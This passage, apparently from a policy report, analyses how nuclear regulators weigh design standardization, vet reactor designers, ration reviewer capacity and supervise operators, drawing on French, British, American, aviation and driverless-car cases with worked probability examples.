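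In the version with patents, costs rose with the amount of nuclear innovation, which the economists attribute to safety improvements that made reactors more complex. A country that freezes its design might therefore save money partly by forgoing safety improvements. The economists do not claim to know how fast designs should change. The published version, Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2015), reports the same general findings on learning, standardization and innovation.

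Standardization didn't make French reactors cheaper over time. The cost per unit of capacity more than doubled between 1980 and 2000, though the rise in the United States was far steeper. Escobar Rangel and Leveque (2015) found that France's larger reactors cost more to build but that EDF also learned from building them, and that costs had risen less than previously estimated.

Standardization may also help reactors run better. *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing in Nuclear Power* compared the operating performance of French and American plants and concluded that France benefited from its standard designs and from having several reactors at most sites. Lacking these advantages substantially reduced the performance of American plants.

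These comparisons depend heavily on France and the United States, which differed in many other ways. France had a single national utility, for example, while the United States had dozens. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, which collected cost data for 349 reactors, notes that the main earlier studies of the two countries covered only 26% of the reactors built worldwide between 1960 and 2010. None of the cost studies measured whether standard designs have fewer dangerous flaws.

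### Shared faults in the French fleet

France went further toward a single design than the United States did. In the 1970s, Framatome held a license for Westinghouse's pressurized-water reactor, and another French company held one for General Electric's boiling-water reactor. France chose the Westinghouse type, mainly because of its price and to keep Framatome busy. OTA says technical superiority was not the reason. Framatome went on to supply the reactors for the whole program.

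By 2002, EDF had built 58 of these reactors in six series of 4 to 18 reactors each. Reactors within a series were nearly identical, and later series had larger reactors. France therefore had one type of reactor and one supplier, but several versions of the design.

In 2016, a number of French reactors were kept shut while steel parts were checked for excess carbon, which can make steel less resistant to cracking. The suspect parts were in the steam generators, the large vessels in which heat from the reactor boils water for the turbines. The problem came from how a few suppliers had forged the steel, so it appeared in more than one series of reactors. A different reactor design would not have prevented it if the designer had bought the same forgings.

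A more disruptive fault appeared in late 2021, when EDF found cracks near welds in the safety injection pipes of a reactor at Civaux. These pipes supply water to the reactor if it loses its normal coolant. The cause was *stress corrosion*, in which mechanical stress and a corrosive environment together crack a metal. The pipes were stainless steel, which engineers had considered resistant to it.

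EDF soon found similar cracks at the three other reactors of the same series, N4, and at Penly, which belongs to an earlier series, P'4. EDF's usual ultrasonic tests were mainly meant to find a different kind of crack. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, EDF reviewed old test results and found that inspectors had wrongly dismissed signs of stress corrosion at Chooz.

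Cracks had weakened pipes that might have broken under heavy stress, so EDF shut down about fifteen reactors, or kept them shut for longer than planned, to inspect them as a precaution. ASN, the French nuclear regulator, agreed with EDF's inspection strategy.

EDF reported that French nuclear output fell by 81.7 terawatt-hours, or 23%, from 2021 to 2022, to 279 terawatt-hours. Corrosion caused only part of the drop, because EDF had already planned long shutdowns for a major overhaul of the fleet and the pandemic had delayed other maintenance. EDF had to buy replacement electricity at prices driven up by the war in Ukraine.

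EDF's investigation showed that the pipe layout was one of the main causes, along with stresses from heat and pressure. Of the 56 reactors operating in France, the 16 most vulnerable were the four N4s and the twelve P'4s, so the differences between series appear to have spared most of the fleet from the worst of the problem. If all 56 had shared the N4's pipe layout, EDF might have had to repair every one.

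Standardization also made the repairs easier to organize. Once EDF knew which series were vulnerable, it could decide to replace the pipes at all twelve P'4 reactors without waiting to find cracks in each. Even so, repairs took five months at some supposedly identical reactors and more than a year at others. An EDF manager told investors there was "no standard timing."

By early 2023, EDF had repaired or begun to repair 10 of the 16 reactors and expected to finish the rest by the end of the year, about two years after the discovery. ASN approved of the decision to replace the pipes but noted that the companies able to do this work, which many plants needed at once, were already under pressure.

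ASN had warned as early as 2013 that France needed enough spare generating capacity to cope with a fault in several reactors at once. Without it, a regulator that finds a serious flaw in all of a country's reactors must choose between blackouts and letting flawed plants run.

### A flaw in fifty plants

Suppose a country has 50 plants, and each design independently has a 2% chance of containing a serious generic flaw. The country could use one design for all the plants, or divide them equally among five or ten designs.

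| Number of designs | Plants per design | Chance that a flaw affects any plants | Chance that flaws affect more than ten plants | Chance that flaws affect all 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 10 | 9.6% | 0.4% | Almost zero |
| 10 | 5 | 18% | 0.1% | Almost zero |

With five designs, the chance that none has a flaw is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%, so the chance that at least ten plants have one is 9.6%. All 50 plants have a flaw only if all five designs do, and the chance of that is about 1 in 300 million.

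The expected number of flawed plants is one in every row of the table. With one design, there is a 2% chance that all 50 plants are flawed. With five designs, each design has a separate 2% chance of a flaw, which would affect its ten plants. Using more designs makes it more likely that some plants are flawed, but much less likely that a very large number are.

The better choice depends on how the harm grows with the number of flawed plants. If 50 flawed plants do five times as much harm as ten, one design and five are equally good. If the country can meet its demand for electricity without ten of its plants but not without twenty, five designs are better, because they reduce the chance of a shortage from 2% to 0.4%.

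One design is better if the first serious flaw does most of the damage. For example, the flaw might cause an accident that leads the government to close every reactor, including the sound ones. The chance of this would be 2% with one design and 9.6% with five.

The calculation so far assumes that each design is equally likely to have a flaw whether the country builds one design or five. Advocates of standardization dispute this. Suppose that a regulator reviewing a single design studies it thoroughly enough to reduce the chance of a flaw to 1%, while a regulator that divides its staff among five designs misses more, and the chance for each rises to 4%. The expected number of flawed plants is then 0.5 with one design and 2 with five. The chance of a shortage is now also lower with one design, at 1% compared with 1.5%. Five designs still protect better against the largest losses, because the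 chance that at least 30 plants have a flaw is about 0.06%, compared with 1% for one design.

Nobody has measured how much attention and experience reduce the chance of a serious flaw. If they lowered the chance only from 2% to 1.9%, the country with one design would gain very little for the risk of losing every plant at once. The reduction can't be estimated from the cost studies, because a company may learn to pour concrete faster without learning anything about cracks in its pipes.

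Five designs may also not be fully independent. If all five use steel from the same forge, and there is a 1% chance that the steel is faulty, there is at least a 1% chance that all 50 plants have a flaw. A regulator that wants the protection of several designs would have to check who supplies their important parts.

A country could instead build a few copies of one design, watch how they perform and then build the rest. This would catch faults that show up early, such as the worn fuel in the Chinese EPR. It would have helped little against the French corrosion, which EDF found at Penly during the reactor's third ten-yearly inspection.

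## Setting the entry standard for designers

Some flaws, like the cracks at Penly, take decades to appear, and even a careful design review will miss a few. A regulator therefore also has to judge the company behind the design, which will have to find, report and repair such flaws. The regulator can examine the company's technical competence, quality assurance, finances, record and safety culture. American nuclear rules cover some of these five much more thoroughly than others.

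### What regulators check in a company

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Contents of applications; technical information* lists 28 items that a designer must submit for a design certification, nearly all of them about the reactor. One item is the applicant's technical qualifications, for which the regulation sets no minimum. A company can cite its engineers' training and experience, its earlier projects and its test facilities. Another item is an explanation of how the design takes account of operating experience, which can come from other companies' reactors.

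The rules are much more detailed on *quality assurance*, the planned checks that give adequate confidence that a part will work in service. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants*, usually known as Appendix B, sets 18 criteria. The people who check quality must be independent enough of cost and schedule pressures to raise safety problems, and must have direct access to managers who can act on them. Someone other than the original designer must verify each design, though that person may work for the same company. The company may hire contractors for any of this work but remains responsible for it. When something significant goes wrong, the company must find the cause, prevent a repeat and tell its management.

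The evidence is mostly paperwork, such as written procedures, audit reports and inspection records that name the inspector, the result and the response to any fault. These records can show that a company inspected a weld, but they are weaker evidence that it interpreted the results correctly. At Chooz, for example, EDF's inspectors tested the pipes but dismissed the signs of corrosion.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed an optional, shorter set of criteria that it calls "internationally aligned." Companies could match their checks more closely to each part's importance, which Appendix B already allows to some extent. The NRC would also stop overseeing some suppliers where it thought this appropriate, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). A regulator should choose these suppliers carefully, because the excess carbon in French steam generators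 came from suppliers' forgings.

None of the 28 items concerns finances. A company that wants to build or run a plant must pass a separate financial test, but the NRC exempted electric utilities from it for operating licenses because their regulated rates should cover the cost of running a plant safely. To pass, a company must have the money or "reasonable assurance" of getting it, which an older NRC paper distinguishes from absolute assurance. Under Part 53, a company need only appear to be financially qualified, which the law firm K&L Gates expects to be easier for non-utilities.

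Regulators don't test designers' finances, which is a little surprising because a bankrupt designer can't help repair the dozens of reactors that may use its design. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in 2017, while its AP1000s were under construction at Vogtle. It survived under new owners, but a smaller designer might not.

A company's *record* is its history of accidents, faults and repairs, and a newcomer has little or none. *Safety culture* is a commitment shared by managers and staff to put safety ahead of competing goals. The NRC set out its expectations for safety culture in a 2011 policy statement, which is not binding. A regulator can interview staff, survey them anonymously and ask whether managers have ever delayed a project over a safety concern. It can also count the problems that employees report, but a low count might mean that the company has few problems or that employees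 are afraid to report them. The corrective-action records that Appendix B requires are probably better evidence, because they show what the company did once it knew about a fault.

### Who gains from a minimum standard

Economists have mostly studied entry standards for professions such as medicine, where the buyer suffers from bad work. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) gave them a starting point. Buyers of used cars can't tell a good car from a bad one, so they offer a price that reflects average quality. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. As they leave the market, average quality falls, and so does the price.

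Leland showed in 1979 that quality can decline in this way in other markets where sellers know more than buyers. A minimum standard removes the worst sellers, so buyers will pay more and some better sellers return. The standard is most likely to help if good quality is cheap to provide and buyers care a lot about quality, keep buying at higher prices and get little value from poor service.

Leland's model assumes that better sellers have better alternatives, so they need a higher price to stay in the market. In a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, Metzger made the opposite assumption and found that licensing is not always desirable. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland acknowledged that even where licensing helps, *certification* may do better. In this literature, certification means telling buyers which sellers meet a standard while letting the others keep selling.

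Leland also considered an industry that writes its own standard. A higher standard shuts out competitors and lets the remaining sellers charge more. The industry gains from the higher price and ignores what buyers lose, so it is likely to set the standard too high. The industry may still enforce a standard well. Gehrig and Jost (1995), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation*, found that suppliers have more reason to police themselves when there are few of them and checking is cheap.

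*Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing* (Shapiro, 1986) treats a license as a minimum amount of training. Sellers choose how much effort to put into each job, and buyers can't check beforehand. Training makes good work easier, which reduces the temptation to skimp. Buyers who care a lot about quality tend to gain, while those who would have accepted something cheaper tend to lose because they have to pay for training they didn't want.

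Licensing seems to do more harm than good in some occupations. Kleiner and Soltas (2022) studied occupations that some American states license and others don't. They estimated that licensing destroys about 12% of the value that workers and consumers get from an occupation, with workers bearing 70% of the loss. Consumers valued the higher quality, but only enough to offset 80% of the higher prices. Licensing appeared to do better in occupations that more states license, so these results may not apply to work that every state considers dangerous.

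These models cover only buyers and sellers, but a nuclear plant can also harm its neighbors. Suppose a utility can save $20 million a year by buying from a poor designer, whose reactors add $90 million a year of expected harm. If the utility would pay for only a tenth of that harm, perhaps because it would go bankrupt first, it would expect to pay $9 million a year to save $20 million. It would therefore choose the poor design even if it knew exactly how dangerous the design was.

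When most of the harm falls on third parties, telling buyers which designers are good is not enough, and the case for a minimum standard no longer depends on buyers' ignorance. The buyers who lose out in Shapiro's analysis do so partly because they can no longer save money at their neighbors' expense.

The standard an industry would write for itself also becomes harder to predict. Designers would still profit from a high standard that excludes rivals, but also from a low one that leaves the public to bear the harm. They might combine the two by demanding decades of experience from newcomers while requiring few improvements to their own designs.

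### When the review makes mistakes

Leland's minimum standard works only if the regulator can tell who meets it. Suppose 20 designers apply, 8 good and 12 poor. A lenient review passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the poor ones, while a strict review passes 70% and 5%.

| Review | Good designers admitted | Poor designers admitted | Poor share of those admitted | Good designers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
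| Lenient | 7.2 | 2.4 | 25% | 0.8 |
| Strict | 5.6 | 0.6 | 10% | 2.4 |

The strict review keeps out 1.8 more poor designers than the lenient one, but also 1.6 more good ones. Under the earlier figures, an accident does $10 billion of damage, each designer saves customers $30 million a year, and the yearly chance of an accident is 0.1% for a good designer and 1% for a poor one. A good designer therefore has a net benefit of $20 million a year, and a poor one a net cost of $70 million. The lenient review produces a net loss of $24 million a year, which is worse than refusing everyone, while the strict review produces a net gain of $70 million a year.

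The lenient review is better if an accident does less than about $5.2 billion of damage, because the good designers a stricter review would reject are then worth more than the damage from the extra accidents. This assumes that every designer is worth the same $30 million. In practice, losing a sixth good designer may matter little to customers if five are already competing, unless the sixth had a much safer or cheaper design.

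A regulator may find it hard to weigh these losses fairly. An accident at a permitted plant is public and leads to an investigation, but nobody can identify the people who would have benefited from a reactor that a good designer never built. Officials who expect blame only for accidents will tend to refuse too many applicants.

The result also depends on who applies. If only 2 of the 20 applicants are good, the same lenient review admits 1.8 good designers and 3.6 poor ones, so two-thirds of the permitted designers are poor. Under the strict review, 39% would still be poor. A regulator with a reputation for easy permits could attract more poor applicants and get worse results without changing its review.

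### How vetting goes wrong

A long review favors companies with money and patience. An applicant may spend hundreds of millions of dollars before it learns that the NRC objects to part of its design. Applicants also help fund the NRC, which gets more than 90% of its budget from fees on applicants and license holders, according to the National Academies. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 lowered the hourly fees for designers of advanced reactors, but fees are the smaller part of an applicant's costs.

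A regulator can check whether its review is selecting for wealth by looking at the applicants that quit. The review probably removed the right companies if most of them left serious safety questions unanswered, but not if most were answering the questions well when they ran out of money. Designers still need some money, since one that can barely afford the review may also struggle to afford its safety tests.

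Regulators can also demand experience that a new design can't have. *The problems with innovation in the nuclear industry* describes a regulator that criticized a novel small reactor for lacking operating experience, relevant test data and evidence of good practice. The designer could get the experience only by running the reactor, which it could not do without a permit. A regulator that demands such experience will tend to approve small changes to old designs and little else. One of the paper's authors, Boydon, was head of licensing at ONR, but he, Hewish and Riekert wrote it for a company that works with the nuclear industry, an industry with an interest in easier approval.

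One suggestion is *staged commissioning*, which means starting a plant in steps and stopping after each one to study the results. Engineers install extra instruments for the early steps, and some plants run without radioactive material at first. Test pilots similarly begin with a short, simple flight over thinly populated land.

The NRC lets a designer combine evidence from analysis, tests, prototypes and operating experience. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* allows a prototype to have extra safety features during its trials. A regulator still has to approve the prototype, and short trials may not reveal the effects of age. Several Comet airliners broke up in the 1950s, probably because repeated flights had weakened their cabins.

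### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators can also trust an experienced designer too much. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorizes manufacturers' employees to do many of the checks for it. Boeing employees did much of this checking on the 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in March 2017. Boeing presented the MAX as a new version of the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967, so the review focused on what had changed.

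One change was MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines affected how the aircraft handled. During development, Boeing made the software more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. The FAA officials who agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual did not know about the extension. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing assumed pilots would recognize a malfunction and correct it within seconds.

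False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boydon and colleagues write that Boeing seems to have hurried the testing for commercial reasons, and that not all pilots had learned what to do if the system failed.

Boeing had decades of experience with the 737, but earlier 737s didn't have MCAS. A regulator can check whether it makes the mistake of reviewing new parts less closely when the designer has a longer record. The FAA could have relied on Boeing's record for familiar parts while examining MCAS as closely as it would a newcomer's work.

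Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors, and the FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. The next month, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS and to adopt formal systems for identifying and managing safety risks. The FAA must approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, and managers may not interfere with those employees. The FAA must also check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on a critical system.

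Congress kept delegation, presumably because the FAA could not do all the work itself. In January 2024, the cover over an unused door opening blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Factory workers had removed the cover and not replaced its bolts, and Boeing could not find a record of the removal. The next month, an expert panel set up under the act reported that Boeing's senior managers and its other employees still viewed the company's safety culture differently.

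### Admitting designers in stages

A regulator that can't tell good designers from poor ones by their applications can give them graded permits and learn from how they perform. Suppose the regulator again uses the lenient review on the 20 applicants, admitting 7.2 good and 2.4 poor designers, but limits each to a tenth of full scale. After a few years, it reviews their performance and again passes 90% of the good ones and 20% of the poor ones. About 6.5 good designers and 0.5 poor ones may then operate at full scale.

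This is better than the single strict review, which admitted 5.6 good designers and 0.6 poor ones. But 2.4 poor designers operate during the trial. If risk is proportional to scale, the chance of an accident during the trial is about 0.3% a year, versus 3.1% if they had all started at full scale.

The calculation assumes that the second review can catch poor designers that the first one missed. If the regulator only rereads the same documents, it will probably make the same mistakes. The trial also has to be long enough for poor work to show, but some accidents are too rare to show up in a trial.

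California has used graded permits for driverless cars for years. A company first tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to offer a commercial service. Rules announced in April 2026 require 50,000 miles in each test phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy trucks, Mishra (2026) reported for Reuters. The company must also prepare a safety case covering the vehicle's hardware, software and operations, according to Automotive Fleet.

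The miles must be relevant to the planned service. For trucks, a December 2025 draft required driving across the full range of conditions in which the company planned to operate, according to FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*. Up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles could be driven in other states.

Many more companies have entered this process than have finished it. In December 2019, 65 companies could test with a driver but only Waymo could test without one, according to Streetsblog SF's *DMV to Allow Testing of Autonomous Light Duty Trucks on CA Roads* (2019). By mid-2023, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had allowed four companies to offer commercial services: Nuro, Waymo, Cruise and Mercedes-Benz. Some of the others ran out of money or never applied for the next permit, so the DMV did not refuse them all.

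The mileage requirement can reveal only fairly common problems. A car that causes a serious crash every 17,000 miles on average still has about a 5% chance of completing 50,000 miles without one. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each death on the road. The companies testing in California drove just over 9 million miles in total in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The state therefore has to rely partly on the safety case and on what happens after it lets a company expand.

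Graded permits also let a regulator move a company back a stage. In October 2023, a car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing but let it keep testing with a safety driver. It also said Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Such misrepresentation could make graded permits ineffective, because companies collect most of the data the regulator uses to decide whether they may advance.

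## How many designs and permit holders a regulator can review and supervise

A regulator needs experienced staff to check what companies tell it, and training people to assess a reactor design takes years. A regulator may therefore be able to review and supervise fewer designers than deserve a permit. In 2008 the British government set an explicit limit because of this constraint.

### The British limit of three designs

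In 2007 the government wanted private companies to build nuclear plants again, and it invited reactor designers to enter Generic Design Assessment. Four applied: AECL of Canada with the ACR-1000, Areva with the EPR, GE-Hitachi with the ESBWR and Toshiba-Westinghouse with the AP1000. The regulators began with a short phase for all four.

The government had warned from the start that its inspectors could assess only three designs at once, according to World Nuclear News' *UK pre-licensing moves*. The UK government's *A White Paper on Nuclear Power*, from January 2008, explains that the second phase contained most of the detailed work, and that the regulators were unlikely to finish more than three designs within 3 to 3½ years. If all four designers passed the first phase and wanted to continue, ministers would compare them on these questions:

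- Could the design be ready for use between 2016 and 2022?
- Would it meet British requirements without significant changes?
- How likely was it that someone would build it in Britain in that period?

To answer the last question, ministers planned to ask "credible nuclear power operators" for letters of support. A company qualified if it ran a nuclear plant anywhere in the world and either ran a power station under British safety rules or had publicly committed to run one. Each could nominate up to three designs and had to rank them and give reasons. Ministers would then recommend three designs and publish their reasoning, but the regulators would decide where to put their staff.

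Every design eventually had to meet the same safety requirements, so the government chose among them based on how best to use reviewers' time, and nobody proposed picking the safest. This is sensible if the requirements are high enough, because a detailed review of a reactor that nobody builds wastes years of work. However, operators may prefer suppliers they already know, and a letter of support doesn't oblige them to buy anything.

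In March 2008 the regulators reported that they had found "no shortfalls" that would rule out any of the four designs, according to NucNet. Two days later the government started the selection and gave designers and operators until April 9 to submit evidence, according to the Department for Business, Enterprise and Regulatory Reform's *Prioritisation process announced for Generic Design Assessment* (2008).

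World Nuclear News' *AECL bows out of UK race* (2008) reports that AECL dropped out just before the deadline to concentrate on selling reactors in Canada. Modern Power Systems noted that this meant the authorities did not have to rank the designs.

GE-Hitachi then suspended the British review of its ESBWR. It was still answering the NRC's questions about the reactor, and each answer changed the American design slightly, so the version under British review kept falling out of date. GE-Hitachi planned to return in 2009, according to World Nuclear News' *GE-Hitachi defers UK licensing effort* (2008), but the ESBWR does not appear among the completed reviews in ONR's *Assessment of reactors*.

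The regulators ended up with two designs to review, one fewer than they had said they could handle, and still finished late. They accepted the EPR in December 2012, more than five years after the first phase began, and the AP1000 in March 2017. A shortage of reviewers doesn't explain all of this delay, because Westinghouse paused its review for several years while it had no British customer.

The government's third question also proved hard to answer. Britain has accepted four designs since 2012, but by 2026 companies were building only the EPR there.

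### Who is in the British queue in 2026

Britain no longer has a fixed limit. The UK government's *Entry to Generic Design Assessment for Advanced Nuclear Technologies* (2022, revised April 2026) lets designers of small and advanced reactors apply at any time. A panel from the energy department and the regulators scores each applicant's plans for the program of work, staff, finance and security from 1 to 5, and every plan must score at least 3.

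Ministers make the final decision, with advice on the regulators' capacity, the applicant's finances and national security. The applicant must agree to pay the regulators' costs, even if it withdraws early. An applicant that ministers turn down can apply again after six months.

The panel judges whether the company is ready for a review that takes about four years, and leaves the reactor's safety to the review. This screening keeps out designers that would take up reviewers' time but couldn't answer their questions. Like an expensive review, it may also keep out a good design from a company with little money.

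The government expects designers to apply only when they are ready, so that regulators will have enough staff for all of them. If the number of credible applicants nears the regulators' capacity, the department can suspend open entry and make designers compete during a fixed period. This could bring back the 2008 limit, perhaps with a different number.

The first four rows below give positions as of June 2026 and come from World Nuclear News' *TerraPower's Natrium reactor begins UK GDA process* (2026). The last row comes from its September article, *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026).

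| Design | Entry | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Rolls-Royce SMR | 2022 | In the third and final step |
| Holtec SMR-300 | December 2023 | In the second step |
| GE Vernova Hitachi BWRX-300 | January 2024 | Finished the second step in December 2025 |
| TerraPower Natrium | June 2026 | In the first step |
| X-energy Xe-100 | Accepted September 2026 | Waiting for the regulators to arrange staff and a timetable |

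The BWRX-300's designer entered it for only the first two of the three review steps. In the second, regulators look for fundamental problems that might rule out a design. Only the third can lead to full acceptance. A shorter review lets regulators help more designers with the same staff, and people are unlikely to mistake it for a permit.

Even companies that want to talk to the regulators before a formal review may have to wait. ONR gives some requests priority over others and schedules meetings when it has staff available.

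The regulators also hope to save time by sharing work with other countries. ONR's *Guidance on assessment of new nuclear power stations* describes an American-British agreement of September 2025 in which they promised to speed up decisions by cooperating on designs that both countries are reviewing. X-energy expects the British to use documents and safety analyses that the NRC has already reviewed. ONR intends to keep making its own decisions, which matters because two regulators that rely on the same analysis can miss the same flaw.

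A separate British list, the Advanced Nuclear Pipeline, gives projects a government endorsement. The UK government's *United Kingdom Advanced Nuclear Pipeline* sets no target or limit for the number of projects. In December 2026 a plan by X-energy and the energy company Centrica for up to twelve reactors at Hartlepool became the first to join, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Next generation nuclear project endorsed*. X-energy's reactor, the Xe-100, still had years of safety review ahead of it, and the endorsement could make it awkward for the regulators to reject the design.

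### How sixty reviewers might divide their time

Suppose a regulator has 60 reviewers, who provide 60 *assessor-years* of work a year, and a full design review takes 150 assessor-years. Over five years the regulator has 300 assessor-years, enough for two full reviews. If it admits six designers and divides the time equally, each gets 50 assessor-years, a third of what a full review takes.

A review with a third of the effort would probably find more than a third of the flaws, because some flaws are easy to spot. Suppose each design has one serious flaw, and a full review has a 90% chance of finding it. If each month of work has the same chance of finding a flaw that earlier work missed, the shorter review has a 54% chance. Two full reviews would miss 0.2 flaws on average, while six short reviews, which take the same total effort, would miss 2.8.

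The regulator could give all six designs a full review by taking them two at a time, but the last two designers would wait ten years for their reviews to start and another five for a decision. To finish all six in five years, the regulator would need 180 reviewers. Applicants' fees could pay for them, but the regulator would still have to find and train them, and many of the best candidates probably already work for the applicants.

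A quick first look at every design would help the regulator choose among them. If it spent 10 assessor-years on each of the six, it would have 240 left, enough for one full review and more than half of another. This screening would be worthwhile if it kept the regulator from spending 150 assessor-years on a design that was bound to fail, but less useful if every design passed, as all four did in Britain.

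A design also needs supervision after the regulator permits it. If each one takes ten reviewers working full time while companies build and run the plants, six designs will occupy all 60 reviewers, leaving nobody to review a seventh. A regulator that temporarily borrows inspectors to clear a queue of applications may therefore end up with more plants and fewer people to supervise them.

### American deadlines and the reactor pilot program

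Unlike Britain in 2008, the NRC does not limit how many designs it will review. Applicants pay for its reviews, so more applications bring in more money, though not immediately more expertise.

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that required the NRC to decide within 18 months on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and within a year on an application to keep an existing one running. The order also required the NRC to cap the hourly fees it collects for a review. The NRC had nine months to propose new rules and 18 months, until November 23, 2026, to finish them. The proposal to rewrite Part 52 came about five months late, and the final version was also running late.

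An 18-month limit is short by past standards. The combined license for the Vogtle reactors took almost four years. In the example above, even if all 60 reviewers worked on a single design for 18 months, they would provide only 90 of the 150 assessor-years it needs. But designers can do some of the work before the 18 months begin. X-energy has been discussing the Xe-100 with the NRC since 2018, according to World Nuclear News.

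The NRC began work on Part 53, its optional set of rules, before the order. Congress had called for it in 2019 because the older rules were written for water-cooled reactors, and designers of other types had to ask for exemptions. The NRC published its proposal in October 2024 and received 152 submissions containing 915 comments. In the proposal, the NRC asked about licensing identical plants at several sites and loading fuel into reactors at the factory. Both could let reviewers examine a design once for many copies.

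The Energy Department has a separate route for test reactors. Under another May 2025 order, it set up a pilot program with the goal of having at least three reactors reach *criticality*, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by July 4, 2026. In August 2025 the department chose eleven projects from ten companies. It authorizes these reactors itself, so the companies do not need an NRC license unless they later want to sell the design.

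In November 2025 one of the ten, Valar Atomics, announced that it had achieved criticality in a test with Los Alamos National Laboratory. The test assembly produced almost no heat, so the test could check the physics of the fuel but not whether a working reactor would stay cool in an accident.

A designer that later applies to the NRC can reuse the Energy Department's findings. The NRC could adjust how deeply it reviews features that the department or the military has already examined, under draft guidance of April 2026 described in the National Law Review's *The NRC Seeks Public Comment by May 18 on Interim Guidance* (2026). The final guidance took effect on November 23, 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

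Supporters of these changes argue that regulators ignore the harm done by slow reviews. The order objects that only two of the reactors the NRC had authorized since 1978 had entered commercial operation. The NRC expects reusing earlier findings to make its reviews more efficient. Some of the time saved would otherwise be spent repeating another agency's calculations.

NRC staff also showed they could work faster. In December 2025 they finished their safety evaluation of TerraPower's planned Natrium plant in Wyoming, about 18 months after accepting the application and well ahead of schedule. The evaluation was only for a construction permit, so TerraPower still needs an operating license.

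Critics fear that reviewers will meet the deadlines by looking less closely. Guerra and Khlaaf, two safety engineers writing for the AI Now Institute, a frequent critic of technology companies, argue that the order weakens the NRC's independence and pushes it to reconsider long-established radiation standards without a tested replacement. Those standards include the assumption that even a small dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer. Citing the pilot program, they also warn that infeasible schedules could put undue pressure on regulators to license novel designs.

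Guerra and Khlaaf also object to plans to speed up licensing by having AI language models draft the documents. They argue that engineers come to understand a plant's safety partly by working out the argument for it, and that a small error in the documents could be catastrophic. Faster drafting could also worsen the shortage of reviewers, because each designer could submit more pages to check.

Critics also worry about openness and outside advice. In January 2026 NPR reported that the Energy Department had rewritten its safety orders for the pilot program and shared them with the companies but not the public. The Vanguard USA reports that in November the NRC narrowed the role of its advisory committee on reactor safety, whose members come from outside the agency's staff.

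Nobody has yet compared how many flaws the fast and slow reviews miss, and it could take decades of operation to find out. A regulator could get an earlier indication by giving a few designs to a second team with no deadline and comparing the results.

### Supervising strong and weak operators

Once plants are running, a regulator can save staff time by inspecting good plants less than bad ones. The NRC has done this since 2000 with a table called the *action matrix*. It rates inspectors' findings and each plant's performance data green, white, yellow or red. For many findings, the color depends on how much the problem increased the estimated core damage frequency. White starts at an increase of 1 in a million per year, yellow at 1 in 100,000 and red at 1 in 10,000.

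The NRC uses the colors to place each plant in one of five columns. A plant in the first column gets only the basic inspections that every plant receives. As a plant's results worsen, the NRC moves it to columns with larger inspections and more senior officials in charge. The NRC does not let a plant in the fifth column operate.

The Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts entered the fourth column in September 2015. A month later its owner, Entergy, announced that it would close the plant by 2019, mainly for financial reasons, and the cost of satisfying the NRC probably contributed. Pilgrim returned to the first column in March 2019 and closed two months later.

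The action matrix is useful only if it identifies the right plants. The NRC had regarded Davis-Besse in Ohio as a good performer, but in March 2002 workers there discovered that acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the high-pressure water. New designs could add another difficulty, because the NRC would need a different way to assign colors for reactors where core damage frequency means little.

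Plant operators also inspect each other. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams that include experts from other companies to review each plant. INPO rates the plants and discusses the results privately with their chief executives. The industry's own insurance company bases premiums partly on these ratings, so a bad rating raises a plant's premium.

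David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on INPO's advisory board, wrote in the Los Angeles Times that INPO has made the nuclear industry safer and more profitable, and recommended a similar body for AI companies. He argues that INPO worked because the industry supplied the best experts, and that reviewers who don't know what to look for can be worse than none. The NRC was tightening its supervision in the same years, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused.

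Peer review may also depend on a regulator that can close plants. INPO had criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's directors a scathing letter, and the company's top two executives soon left. The plant stayed shut for about two years.

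### Paying for another company's accident

American reactor owners have a financial reason to watch each other. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each site carries $500 million of liability insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that, every large reactor's owner must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly installments of at most about $25 million. With a small surcharge for legal costs, the insurance and these contributions provide about $16 billion.

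Suppose one of 95 reactors has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an accident that uses up the whole fund. The expected cost to each of the other reactors is $158,000 a year, or about $15 million in total. A company with one reactor has little reason to spend much on improving somebody else's plant, but the owners as a group have reason to. This is probably one reason they were willing to pay for INPO.

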